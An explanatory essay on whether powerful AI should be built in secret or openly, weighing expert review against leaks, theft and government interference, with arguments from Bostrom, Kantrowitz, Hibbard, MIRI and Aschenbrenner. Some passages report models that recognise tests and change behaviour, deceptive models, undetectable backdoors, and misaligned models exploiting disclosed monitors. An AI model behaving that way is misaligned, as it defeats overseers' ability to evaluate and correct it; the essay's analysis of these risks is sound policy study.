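# Secrecy or openness in building powerful AI: expert review against espionage and interference

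## The choice between review and concealment

Any company, state body or group planning to build a very powerful AI has to decide who else may examine it. Qualified outsiders can find dangerous mistakes before the system does harm, but they can also copy what they see, pass it on, or try to stop the project. The dispute over secrecy and openness is about how to weigh these effects against each other. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks, because a mistake or theft may be impossible to undo. There are roughly three positions: build in the open, build in secret, or disclose some things to some people.

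*Self-improving AGI*, a 2011 thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, made an early and plain version of the argument. Its author, who came from psychology and had no plans to work on AI, expected the public to ignore AGI as long as it looked like science fiction and to turn hostile once it looked real. The author considered the threat at least as serious as nuclear warheads, and doubted that governments excluded from the work would let someone else finish it. The author therefore proposed a partly secret international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would describe its system as roughly human-level and conceal its ability to improve itself. The author thought open discussion did no harm yet but might in a decade or so.

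A commenter called JoshuaZ raised two objections to secrecy. The first was that almost all code contains mistakes and more readers find more of them, which is why cryptographers presume that an unpublished cipher is weak. The second was that teams working in secret cannot warn one another. If one team learns that a line of research leads to an AI that only seems benign, others may pursue it without knowing the danger. JoshuaZ also thought that a project caught lying about its system would lose people's trust. The author agreed and added that the backlash after a leak would be "absolutely fatal".

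Someone else replied that the comparison with ciphers fails because the well-tested ciphers were not the first versions anybody ran, and earlier ones could be slightly wrong without ruining the world. An AGI may not allow for such errors, and if its code is public, careless people can copy and run it. This is a good argument against publishing code that anyone can run, but a weaker one against review, since checking a system before its first run is worth more if a bad first run may leave no chance to fix it.

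Another commenter argued that secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and has all the money it needs, because outsiders interfere less. But if the project is wrong, secrecy keeps away people who would have found its mistakes, funded it or tested its ideas. So the choice depends on how likely the project is to be wrong, and on how much harm outsiders would do if it were right.

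### What there is to disclose

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". A project can be open about its goals, for example, while it guards its code. This description is more useful than the all-or-nothing view in much of the 2011 thread. For a project that builds AGI, seven items need separate treatment, including safety cases and weights. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.

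| What the project discloses | Who could act on it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the system | Governments, rivals, the public | Regulate, seize or protest against the project; start or speed up a competing one |
| Capabilities | Governments, rivals, thieves | Time an intervention; judge whether the system is worth stealing; prepare for its effects |
| Goals and plans | The public, possible partners, rivals | Object, bargain, or trust the project enough to race less hard |
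| Safety case | Independent experts, regulators, attackers | Find gaps in the argument; learn which protections it leans on |
| Safety methods | Other projects, attackers | Adopt them; work around them |
| Algorithms and code | Rivals, foreign states, independent programmers | Build a similar system if they have the chips and data; find bugs |
| Weights | Anyone with enough computing hardware | Run the model, remove its protections, and skip the cost of training |

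Different kinds of openness can have opposite effects on the same danger. Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to nationalise the project, because officials can see when and where to step in, but that openness about science and code makes it harder, because many people in several countries then have the knowledge and there is less left to seize. His verdict on openness therefore depends on the kind.

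Items within a single row also differ. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider what harm could come from disclosing each piece of information about the models that AI companies use for their own research and engineering. News that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal use is of very little use to a thief, but it may lead competitors to speed up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues also separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch specific violations by hostile users or by the model itself. Describing alignment practices will generally not reveal a particular weakness, but describing a particular monitor or filter might, and they count misaligned models as well as human adversaries among those who could exploit it.

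### Flaws in networks and bugs in code

JoshuaZ's first objection is based on experience with written software. If a program charges a customer twice, some instruction causes it. A patient reader can find that line, explain the error and correct it, and a second reader can check the work.

A trained neural network has no such line. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that an ordinary program does something because a human programmed it in, whereas AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. The developers choose the general design, the data and the training procedure. Training produces matrices holding billions of numbers, and nobody wrote any of those numbers to do a particular job.

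Here, a bug is a fault in ordinary code, including the code that runs the training, while a flaw is anything in the system, its training or its safety argument that makes the system behave in ways its builders didn't intend. Bug-free training code can still produce a flawed model, for instance if it rewards answers that please a grader over answers that are true. Opening the code to a thousand programmers would help with bugs but might not fix a flaw like this.

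Reviewers can instead test the model's behaviour, inspect its training data, or study its internal workings. In behavioural testing, they run the model on many inputs and look for bad outputs. Nobody can try every input, and a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of its honesty; Amodei compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap". In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the report cautions that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release on the report. Adding more testers does not solve this problem if the model recognises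 all of them as testers.

Inspecting a model's training means searching the data and reward signals for anything that could have taught it an unwanted habit. Outsiders seldom have these records, and there are too many for any person to read.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the closest thing to reading the code. Amodei reports that by April 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million "features" (combinations of artificial neurons that stand for a recognisable concept) in one medium-sized model. Anthropic suspected that even a small model has a billion or more, which would mean it had found about 3% of the total at best. The method still has some practical use. When one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and challenged others to work out what was wrong, several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools.

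A determined saboteur may be able to evade all of these methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the reviewer has the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a large class of deep feedforward networks. Both results concern deliberate sabotage, whereas nobody is trying to hide an accidental flaw, unless the model itself is.

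This makes the original dilemma harder. Anyone can read published source code at no risk to its owner beyond the publication itself. A useful reviewer of a network needs at least the running model, and probably does better with the training records and the weights, which are among the most damaging things to lose. The access that helps reviewers find more problems also increases what they could leak.

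### How many reviewers?

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, predicts in its 2025 post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a secretive project would have only a few dozen people working out whether the first AGI is trustworthy. It expects the White House to hesitate to bring in many outside experts "since each one is a leak risk". The post's guess is that disclosure would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. Whether a project should want that much help depends on what each additional person would find and how much they would give away.

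A toy calculation shows the shape of the problem. Its numbers are invented, and none of them is an estimate of anything. Call the cost of a fatal flaw that nobody notices 1. Such a flaw is present with probability 0.3. Each reviewer, independently of the rest, finds it with probability 5%, and the project fixes whatever its reviewers find. Each reviewer also leaks with probability 0.2%. A leak costs 0.3, and a second leak adds nothing to the first. With *n* reviewers:

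expected loss = 0.3 × 0.95^n + 0.3 × (1 − 0.998^n)

The first term is the chance that the flaw exists and every reviewer misses it. The second is the chance that at least one reviewer leaks, multiplied by the cost of a leak. (The 0.3 at the front is a probability in one term and a cost in the other; they match by accident.)

The expected loss is 0.30 with no reviewers and 0.12 with 20. It reaches a minimum of about 0.047 near 66 reviewers, when most of the remaining risk is of a leak. It then rises, reaching 0.26 with 1,000 reviewers, only slightly better than with none. The first reviewer reduces the risk from the flaw by 0.015 and increases the risk from leaks by 0.0006, so the benefit is 25 times the harm. Later reviewers mostly look for something an earlier one has already found, but each adds nearly the same risk of a leak. The benefit of adding a reviewer therefore shrinks until, at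 around the 66th, it only offsets the added risk of a leak.

The commenter who thought that secrecy suits a project that is already right is correct, within limits. If the chance of a fatal flaw is below about 1.2% instead of 30%, the best number of reviewers is zero. But a project would have to be nearly 99% sure that it had no such flaw, and Bostrom gives a reason to distrust that confidence. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about their system's capabilities but much less about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

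The example also leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions could reverse its advice. First, real reviewers are not independent. They learn from the same papers, use the same tools and tend to miss the same things. If none of the reviewers can detect a certain half of all fatal flaws, the best number of reviewers drops only slightly, to about 52, but the loss at that number is 0.19, four times what it was. So a count of reviewers is not much use without some idea of how different they are and whether the hundredth finds anything the first ten missed.

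Leaks also differ in how much harm they do. A stolen safety case is embarrassing and may help attackers, but stolen weights give the thief the system itself. Suppose reviewers see only documents, so that a leak causes a loss of 0.03, but each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw falls to 1%. The expected loss is then lowest with about 490 reviewers, at about 0.021, which is less than half the original minimum. Many reviewers with limited access would therefore do better than a few with good access. This result depends entirely on the 1% figure, however. If the flaw is in the weights and has left no trace in the documents, the chance of finding it is zero, and adding reviewers only increases the risk of a leak.

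Rivals may also speed up just because they hear that the system exists, even if no reviewer leaks anything. The harm from this is the same whether the project admits ten reviewers or a thousand. On the invented numbers, concealment without any review becomes the better choice only if the harm from the news exceeds about 0.25, which is close to the whole harm from a leak. AI Futures Project thinks the real harm is much lower, because it expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. The announcement also does no extra harm if rivals have already found out by other means, and one participant in 2011 thought secrecy was more or less impossible in the age of the internet.

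The calculation also assumes that a project fixes the problems its reviewers find. Managers in a hurry may decide that a finding is implausible or too expensive to fix, and AI Futures Project concedes that even under its proposals the same few people would make the final decisions. The calculation also counts every leak as a loss. A participant in the *Self-improving AGI* thread asked whether it would be better for the public to know about such a project, and to forbid it or watch it closely, than for some group to botch it in secret. A leak would add to the losses if it gave the weights to a criminal gang, but it would prevent the loss that reviewers were meant to prevent if it led a competent government to halt a project with an unnoticed fatal flaw.

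## The case for building in the open

People who want AGI built in the open think spreading knowledge about the system does more good than harm, because it brings in critics the project did not choose and keeps its owners from having sole control of the technology. They therefore dispute the reviewer calculation, which counted everything outsiders take away as a loss.

The argument for openness is older than most of the worry about AGI. Arthur Kantrowitz's *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) is about military technology in the Cold War. Kantrowitz, a professor of engineering at Dartmouth College, took the phrase from the physicist Niels Bohr. He granted that openness gives information to adversaries, but argued that in a long peacetime rivalry an open society gains more from it than they do. He mentions AI only near the end, in a short list of technologies whose military uses could matter as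 much as nuclear weapons.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, argued for developing AI openly in *Open Source AI* (2008). In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI with a promise to share what it built. Ben Goertzel, a founder of the open-source AGI project OpenCog, defended open development in *Transparent AGI* (2016).

### Cherished errors

Kantrowitz starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trial and the elimination of error, and he thinks secrecy damages both. A new idea usually gets a hearing inside a hierarchy only after its inventor has convinced people outside it, which is much harder if the project is secret. Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open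 science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project such a dispute almost inevitably becomes a political battle that the stronger side wins regardless of the evidence.

A fatal flaw in an AGI could easily be an error its developers cherish. Suppose the flaw lies in a training method on which the chief scientist has staked a career, and correcting it would delay the project by a year. Confidential reviewers might find the flaw but fail to persuade the project to correct it. Published criticism also reaches people who do not work for the project's managers, so Kantrowitz's point favours public review over more confidential reviewers.

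Kantrowitz's best evidence is an objection to open research on ciphers from Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States. As Kantrowitz tells it, the agency feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets would show other countries that their codes were insecure. If so, it must have believed that those countries' secret programmes would miss what a few academics could find, and Kantrowitz asks why American secret programmes should be any different. One answer is that the NSA probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. The essay gives few other examples, and Kantrowitz admits that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias toward openness.

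Kantrowitz's proposal was fairly modest. He wanted the government to fund unclassified research separate from its secret missile-defence programme, so that the public could judge whether the defence would work. Particular designs for decoy warheads would stay secret. He also thought that secrecy gradually corrupts an organisation, as people see colleagues use it to hide failures and get ahead. He believed that a new organisation whose staff will not tolerate such abuses may work well in secret for a short time, and that this had happened in the Second World War. An AGI project that went secret only for its last year or two might fit that exception, though Kantrowitz gives no figure for how long such an organisation keeps working well.

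Hibbard wants as many intelligent people as possible to examine an AI's design because he doubts that anyone can prove the AI will remain friendly to humans. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed an AI whose designers could prove that it would stay friendly as it changed. Hibbard objects that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He would publish the design even with a proof, since proposed proofs often contain errors and somebody has to check that the real system meets the proof's conditions.

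Goertzel cares more about the variety of reviewers than about their number. He thinks commercial goals, even harmless ones, lead a company's staff to overlook certain risks. His concern applies to the weakest point of the reviewer calculation, where the loss quadrupled once all the reviewers shared a blind spot. People who choose reviewers for their own project will probably choose those who think like them. If they publish their work, they no longer control who reviews it, though this doesn't guarantee variety.

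Both men had in mind designs that people can read. For a trained network, full publication would have to include the weights.

### Copies in careless hands

The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection within days of OpenAI's founding, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work while she is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on, so the least careful person in the world decides how much testing the AI gets.

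The risk of reckless use rises with the number of groups that have a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 1% chance of running its copy recklessly before the review is finished. With 100 independent groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Waiting to publish until the review is complete would avoid this danger but give up most of the benefit, because outsiders were supposed to do the reviewing.

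Some people who favoured transparency also worried about open-sourcing advanced AI. In 2016 Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues launched a petition for transparent AI with an article that compared AI's technical vulnerabilities to those in cyber security. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety, replied to Hibbard's message to the petition's supporters, *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She thought it was very important to be transparent about how AI works and what people use it for, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if laypeople got hold of buggy code.

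One of Hibbard's answers, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is that he expects the first human-level AI to require large computing resources. Another, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, is that algorithms alone are not much help to "bad guys", because their systems would also need data about the world and others could detect them gathering it. These answers are reasonable if a project publishes only its algorithms, since a person without a data centre can do little with instructions for training an AGI. They are much weaker if the project publishes the model's weights, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it and doesn't require the training data.

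Hibbard's other answer, in *Open Source AI*, is that competent and well-meaning people should build AI faster than the malicious and incompetent, and use it to stop them. This needs time, and he expected gradual progress up to human level, then perhaps years or decades before any explosive increase in intelligence. Alexander feared AI could jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks or months, too fast for anyone to respond. He conceded that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly.

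Goertzel thinks the choice between secrecy and openness depends on what an AGI turns out to be. If it is a simple trick that gives its owner an enormous advantage, he sees a reasonable argument for secrecy, provided one trusts the owner. If it is a large assembly of different components, he thinks a diverse community has more to contribute, and the design will leak anyway as employees change jobs. Trained networks fit neither description well. Their general design is fairly simple and widely known, but training them is expensive and produces a file that anyone can copy. Goertzel's argument for involving a diverse community therefore applies to much of the work on such a system, but his argument for secrecy may apply to the file.

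### Self-deception about safety

A project's staff may believe that their system is safer than it is, even if they are willing to admit mistakes. Bostrom's point about feedback makes this likely, because developers can easily check whether their model writes working programs but may get no clear evidence that it will turn against them until it does. Outsiders who do not share the team's optimism can correct it, and their help should benefit safety more than capability.

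Secrecy keeps outsiders from making the AI safer, but it also keeps them from making it more capable. If openness sped up both kinds of work equally, dangerous systems would arrive sooner, so Bostrom's argument depends on openness helping safety work more. He suggests that safety work suffers more from groupthink and gains more from a fresh view, though he calls this speculation. He also thinks outsiders may be more willing than insiders to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it while the developer has private reasons to want capability.

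Outsiders may not behave this way. Bostrom notes that they may prefer capability work because it shows off their skill better or is more fun. Safety research may also be harder to divide among many scattered people. And less conscientious contributors could dilute the priorities of an unusually conscientious project, although Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

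The self-deception argument still holds against most of these doubts, because a project can get an independent judgement of safety without inviting everyone to improve the model. For the same reason, it supports full publication less strongly than Kantrowitz's argument does.

### Nobody in sole command

The case OpenAI's founders made for openness was mainly about power. In a May 2015 email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In its founding announcement (2015), OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents, but it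 did not mention outsiders finding flaws.

Musk argued, in a remark Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In an exchange Alexander reprints, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain criminals, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

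The founders set a safety limit on how widely AI should be spread. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which reprints the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both describe the aim as spreading AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

Hibbard reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of corruption. The people who design and pay for a superhuman AI make decisions for all humanity, whether they like it or not, and the stakes will tempt them to serve themselves. He thinks the public can prevent this only if it can see their work, including the design. He doesn't think AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, where he accepts that secrecy has arguably benefited humanity. An elite would destroy wealth and lose legitimacy by using its nuclear weapons, but it would gain power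 by using AI selfishly.

Bostrom mainly objects that many AIs may not restrain one another. If different laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may all contain the same flaw and fail in the same way. Even AIs with different flaws might not protect people, just as competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. Defenders of openness can reply that more people will be looking for a shared flaw, and Goertzel points out that any group can take the code and develop its own version. But the new version keeps the flaw until somebody finds it. Bostrom considers it unclear whether openness would make AIs more or less diverse overall.

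Openness could even help a small group take control. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, the chance of finding a particular idea is

one researcher: p = 1 − e^(−ry)

a group of *n* researchers: q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If everyone works in secret, each team has to find all *k* ideas itself, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. With 20 researchers and an *ry* of 0.1, the group is about 750 times as likely to succeed if the AI needs three ideas, and about 62,000 times as likely if it needs five. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the group is only 20 times as likely to find it first. Openness therefore gives a small team a much better chance, and if computing power is plentiful, the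 team that adds the last idea might take control of the future. If computing power is scarce, openness favours whoever owns the most of it.

Bostrom observes that a project that can stop being open whenever it likes has made no credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. In February 2023, Musk complained that OpenAI had become a "closed source" company (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI has since said that it advances its mission by building widely available tools, and that it also makes open-source contributions. People who use such a tool through the company get some of its benefits, but the company still controls it.

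### Fewer reasons to interfere

The remaining argument goes back to Bohr. *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb*, published in The Conversation, reports that when Bohr learned of the Anglo-American atomic bomb project in 1943, he urged the two governments to tell their Soviet allies about it. He expected that secret research would make each side fear the other's breakthroughs, and that this fear would drive an arms race. Kantrowitz records that Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill, so nobody found out whether he was right.

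A government that suspects a rival of hiding an AGI breakthrough has reason to start its own secret project, steal the rival's work or sabotage it. If the work is public, rivals can download it instead of stealing it, and attacking the researchers would not take their knowledge out of circulation. Openness is also some evidence that the builders do not plan to impose their own values on everyone else. Goertzel adds that the public is more likely to see a closed commercial AGI as a way for a small elite to manipulate people, and that this could provoke hackers to tamper with it. Bostrom thinks developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

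Openness protects a project better against thieves than against people who want to stop it. A government that considers AGI too dangerous to build has the same reason to interfere whether or not it can read the code, and an open project may be easier to infiltrate. Hibbard expects democratic governments to win a race based on an open design because they control the most resources, and he says that AI can prevent others from developing AI. A government that expects to lose that race would also have a motive to attack the likely winner's data centres, even though the design is open.

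Hibbard's evidence that openness brings out the best in people is his own experience. In 1989 he released Vis5D, an open-source program for three-dimensional visualisation, and none of the things he had feared happened. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and governments had little to gain by sabotaging Vis5D.

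## The case for building in secret

People who want AGI built in secret mostly accept that outside reviewers would find mistakes in the project's work. They doubt that the project would have time to fix them, because the information it gave away could allow a careless rival to finish first or a government to shut it down.

### Raids and copies

In *Re: Is this safe/prudent?*, a message to the Extropians mailing list for futurists, Anders Sandberg (2003) considered how governments might react to AI. He laid out eight scenarios, based on whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, whether building the first such AI (a "seed") would take a huge effort, and whether people would expect the result to be powerful. The worst scenario for independent developers is that seeds are easy to build and officials believe they are powerful. Sandberg's forecast for that scenario was "Expect marines kicking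 in doors," with officials treating amateur AI programmers like people making bioweapons at home.

Someone who believes in easy seeds should therefore spread the idea only if they want the raids. A megalomaniac, or anyone who thinks they could do it right, had "better hack away in secrecy". Sandberg was hardly endorsing this, and added that if he believed in easy seeds, he would be seriously worried about other people working on them in cellars.

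Training a large network costs far more than amateurs can afford, so today's projects belong among Sandberg's hard cases, where officials worry about other large projects and ignore amateurs. In those cases, he advised builders to go public if they expected a place in a central project they approved of, or a fair chance against its rivals. He advised them to keep quiet if they distrusted the central project.

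A government could also leave the project alone until the system is nearly finished, copy it, and run the copy without the remaining safety work. This requires officials who understand AGI well enough to want it but don't grasp its dangers, and such a government might already have its own project. Even then, copying the system could be quicker than catching up. Inventors often overestimate the danger that someone will steal their ideas, because it is hard to interest anyone in an unproven idea, but a system that visibly works would be an obvious target.

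### The argument from the lead

The most important argument for secrecy concerns the project's lead over its nearest rival. Bostrom makes the argument in two parts.

Suppose some of the work of making an AI safe takes six months and can't begin until everything else works, because it depends on the details of the finished system. A project with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish six months ahead. A project with a two-month lead could also make its AI safe, but it would finish four months after a rival that skipped the work had started running its own AI.

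Openness shortens the front-runner's lead because it gives everyone the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code. Competitors then differ only in computing power and data, so more of them are close to the front. This makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait for safeguards.

The second part concerns safety measures that make an AI weaker. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a year, it would do as much as the unsafe version does in less than four days, so even a long head start would soon be worth little once a rival switched on the unsafe version. Bostrom answers that the leader may need to put up with the slow version only for a while, and could use that time to find a control method that slows the AI less, or to reach enough agreement among the world's powers to stop anyone from launching the fast version. This part of the argument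 therefore requires more of the leader, who has to solve a technical or a political problem before the lead runs out.

Alexander's Dr. Good needs a lead for a similar reason. If AI improves very quickly, she can learn little about how a superhuman system will behave by testing a predecessor about as clever as a cow, so she has to prepare the weaker system carefully before it develops further. Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to preventing a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for making a bomb from car parts. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench.

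Alexander also thought that one company using AI to dominate everyone else was a much smaller danger than extinction. He argued that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. His first point assumes that the government notices in time. He conceded that a company might outgrow the government in secret, which he found "sort of scary" but preferable to the risk of human extinction.

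Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted much of this argument in a 2016 email to his colleagues. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the main passage on his blog in 2024. Sutskever argued that if a "hard takeoff" (a very fast rise to superhuman ability) occurs, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, because it helped with recruitment.

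### Closed projects

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017, Yudkowsky lists six things a project would need to use a lead well, and grades projects on each. Three concern its people: trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and a deep understanding of how hard it is to make an AGI do what its builders intend. The others are enough resources to stay ahead, the ability to keep research inside the project ("closure"), and security against spies.

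| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Staff may decline to publish, at some personal cost | A closed group within the project keeps dangerous findings to itself | Everyone agrees with closure and learns only what they need to know |
| Security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Encrypted files; members of the closed group sign secrecy agreements | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without an unusual effort |
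| Resources | Enough money, researchers and computers to attract more | Can get chosen work done at least a year ahead of most others | A two-year lead over everyone |

The grades follow from how Yudkowsky expected the last stage to go. He thought the project would have to spend at least a year with an AGI before it could safely use it to stop others from destroying the world. During that time, he believed, anyone could make the AGI catastrophically dangerous by removing its protections, and he expected the world to end if the code leaked widely. He thought a leak of the main ideas would also lead to disaster, but more slowly, because a rival could then build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. He wanted the technical leaders to have a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly tried to publish the AI.

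The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made secrecy the default for its own theoretical work. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explains that most results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

MIRI could not tell which of its results would be dangerous. If they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes programs more reliable but no faster, MIRI would want everyone to have them. They might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. A theory of how to aim an AI safely might likewise help others build more powerful AIs, and it could take MIRI years to find out whether it would.

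MIRI also found that its researchers avoided promising thoughts while they worried about the consequences of publishing them. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, though something other than secrecy may explain this. MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because outsiders would give it less feedback, donors would find its work harder to judge, and it would have fewer chances to try out new researchers.

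Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called for much stricter secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted laboratories to protect both weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries that make training work. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent, because laboratories were already making the discoveries that AGI would need, whereas the weights of AGI did not exist yet. He thought those discoveries could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He argued that a lead of one to two years would let the United States spend an extra six months on safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

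Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. The next year, a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. With no published figure to correct him, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Historians disagree about how much the error mattered, but the example shows how secrecy can preserve a lead by leaving a rival's mistakes uncorrected. Defenders of openness also base their case on the fact that publication corrects mistakes.

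An AGI project has reason to correct some of its rivals' mistakes, because those mistakes can kill people in other countries. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is unambiguously good if it doesn't reveal too much else. Such openness is also consistent with protecting a project's lead, since a rival doesn't move faster by copying a safety method. But MIRI's example suggests that a project can't always tell a safety method from a discovery that would help its rivals.

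### Weights, methods and existence

A project can guard its weights, guard its methods, or hide its existence. People who call all three "secrecy" tend to defend one with arguments that support another.

| Reason for secrecy | Guarding the weights | Guarding the methods | Hiding the existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government may raid or seize the project | No help | May hurt, by leaving more to seize | Helps while it lasts |
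| Someone may run a stolen copy | Helps most | Helps against thieves who could train their own | Helps, because thieves don't know to look |
| The project needs to keep its lead | Helps | Helps | Helps only if the news alone makes rivals speed up |
| Researchers think more freely in private | No help | Helps | No help |

The argument that secrecy preserves a lead clearly supports guarding weights and methods. A rival that gets the weights has caught up, and one that gets the methods can catch up if it has the chips. But a rival that hears only that an AGI exists has learned nothing about how to build one, though it might respond by working harder or taking less care. Bostrom cites a simple model in which better knowledge of each other's capabilities makes a race more dangerous. If rivals are already working as fast as they can, as AI Futures Project expects, hiding the system's existence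 preserves little of the lead.

The best-known advocates of secrecy don't ask projects to hide their existence. MIRI announced that it was keeping research to itself. Yudkowsky gives his "excellent" grade for resources to a single project that much of the research community recognises as the good one and wants to join, so researchers would have to know about it. OpenAI now works roughly as Sutskever proposed, announcing its strongest models and selling access to them but keeping their weights and most details of their training to itself.

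Sandberg's raids are the main reason to hide a system's existence as well as guard its weights. Hiding its existence also has the greatest drawback of any kind of secrecy, since independent experts can't offer to check a system they don't know about. A project that guards only its weights can still invite them to check its system.

### Who gets the extra time

A lead gives a project time for safety work but doesn't ensure that the project does any. If the project is careless, secrecy protects the wrong group's lead and keeps out people who might have objected. Bostrom's warning that most groups will think themselves unusually careful applies here, because any project that believes it is Alexander's Dr. Good will find the argument for protecting its lead appealing.

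Yudkowsky's criteria make this problem worse. He wrote that people with only ordinary caution may be unable to recognise the deeper caution he thinks an AGI project needs. In 2017 he thought a new project could essentially get it only by trusting him or Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI. He may have been right, but outsiders can't check, and neither can a project that lacks this caution. A project that wants to justify its secrecy therefore needs evidence of its care that outsiders can judge.

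Secrecy can also cause the interference it is supposed to prevent. Bostrom notes that trying to hide something sometimes draws attention to it. Hibbard wanted the public to overwhelmingly oppose secret, large-scale AI projects, and the discovery of one would help create that opposition. This objection is strongest against hiding the existence of a system, since few people are alarmed when a company guards its valuable files. Even so, Yudkowsky doubted that a project could get military-grade security without doing more harm than good, because he did not trust anyone able to provide it.

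Security also takes time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that protection against the most capable states would greatly slow safety research and all other work. Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown well worth it. At that rate, a project two years from AGI would finish almost three months late, which is worth accepting to protect a one-year lead but not a two-month one.

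The order in which a project makes these choices matters too. Bostrom points out that if AGI is still far off, today's discoveries will probably have spread by the time they matter, so a project would lose little by publishing now and closing later. But a project can't take back what it has published, and if opening up later is easier than closing, starting open gives up a useful option. MIRI valued being able to decide later what to release and to whom, but admitted that delay gives others less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort finding it again. Delaying outside review has a similar drawback, because experts admitted a month before launch can't make up for the years they might have spent looking for flaws.

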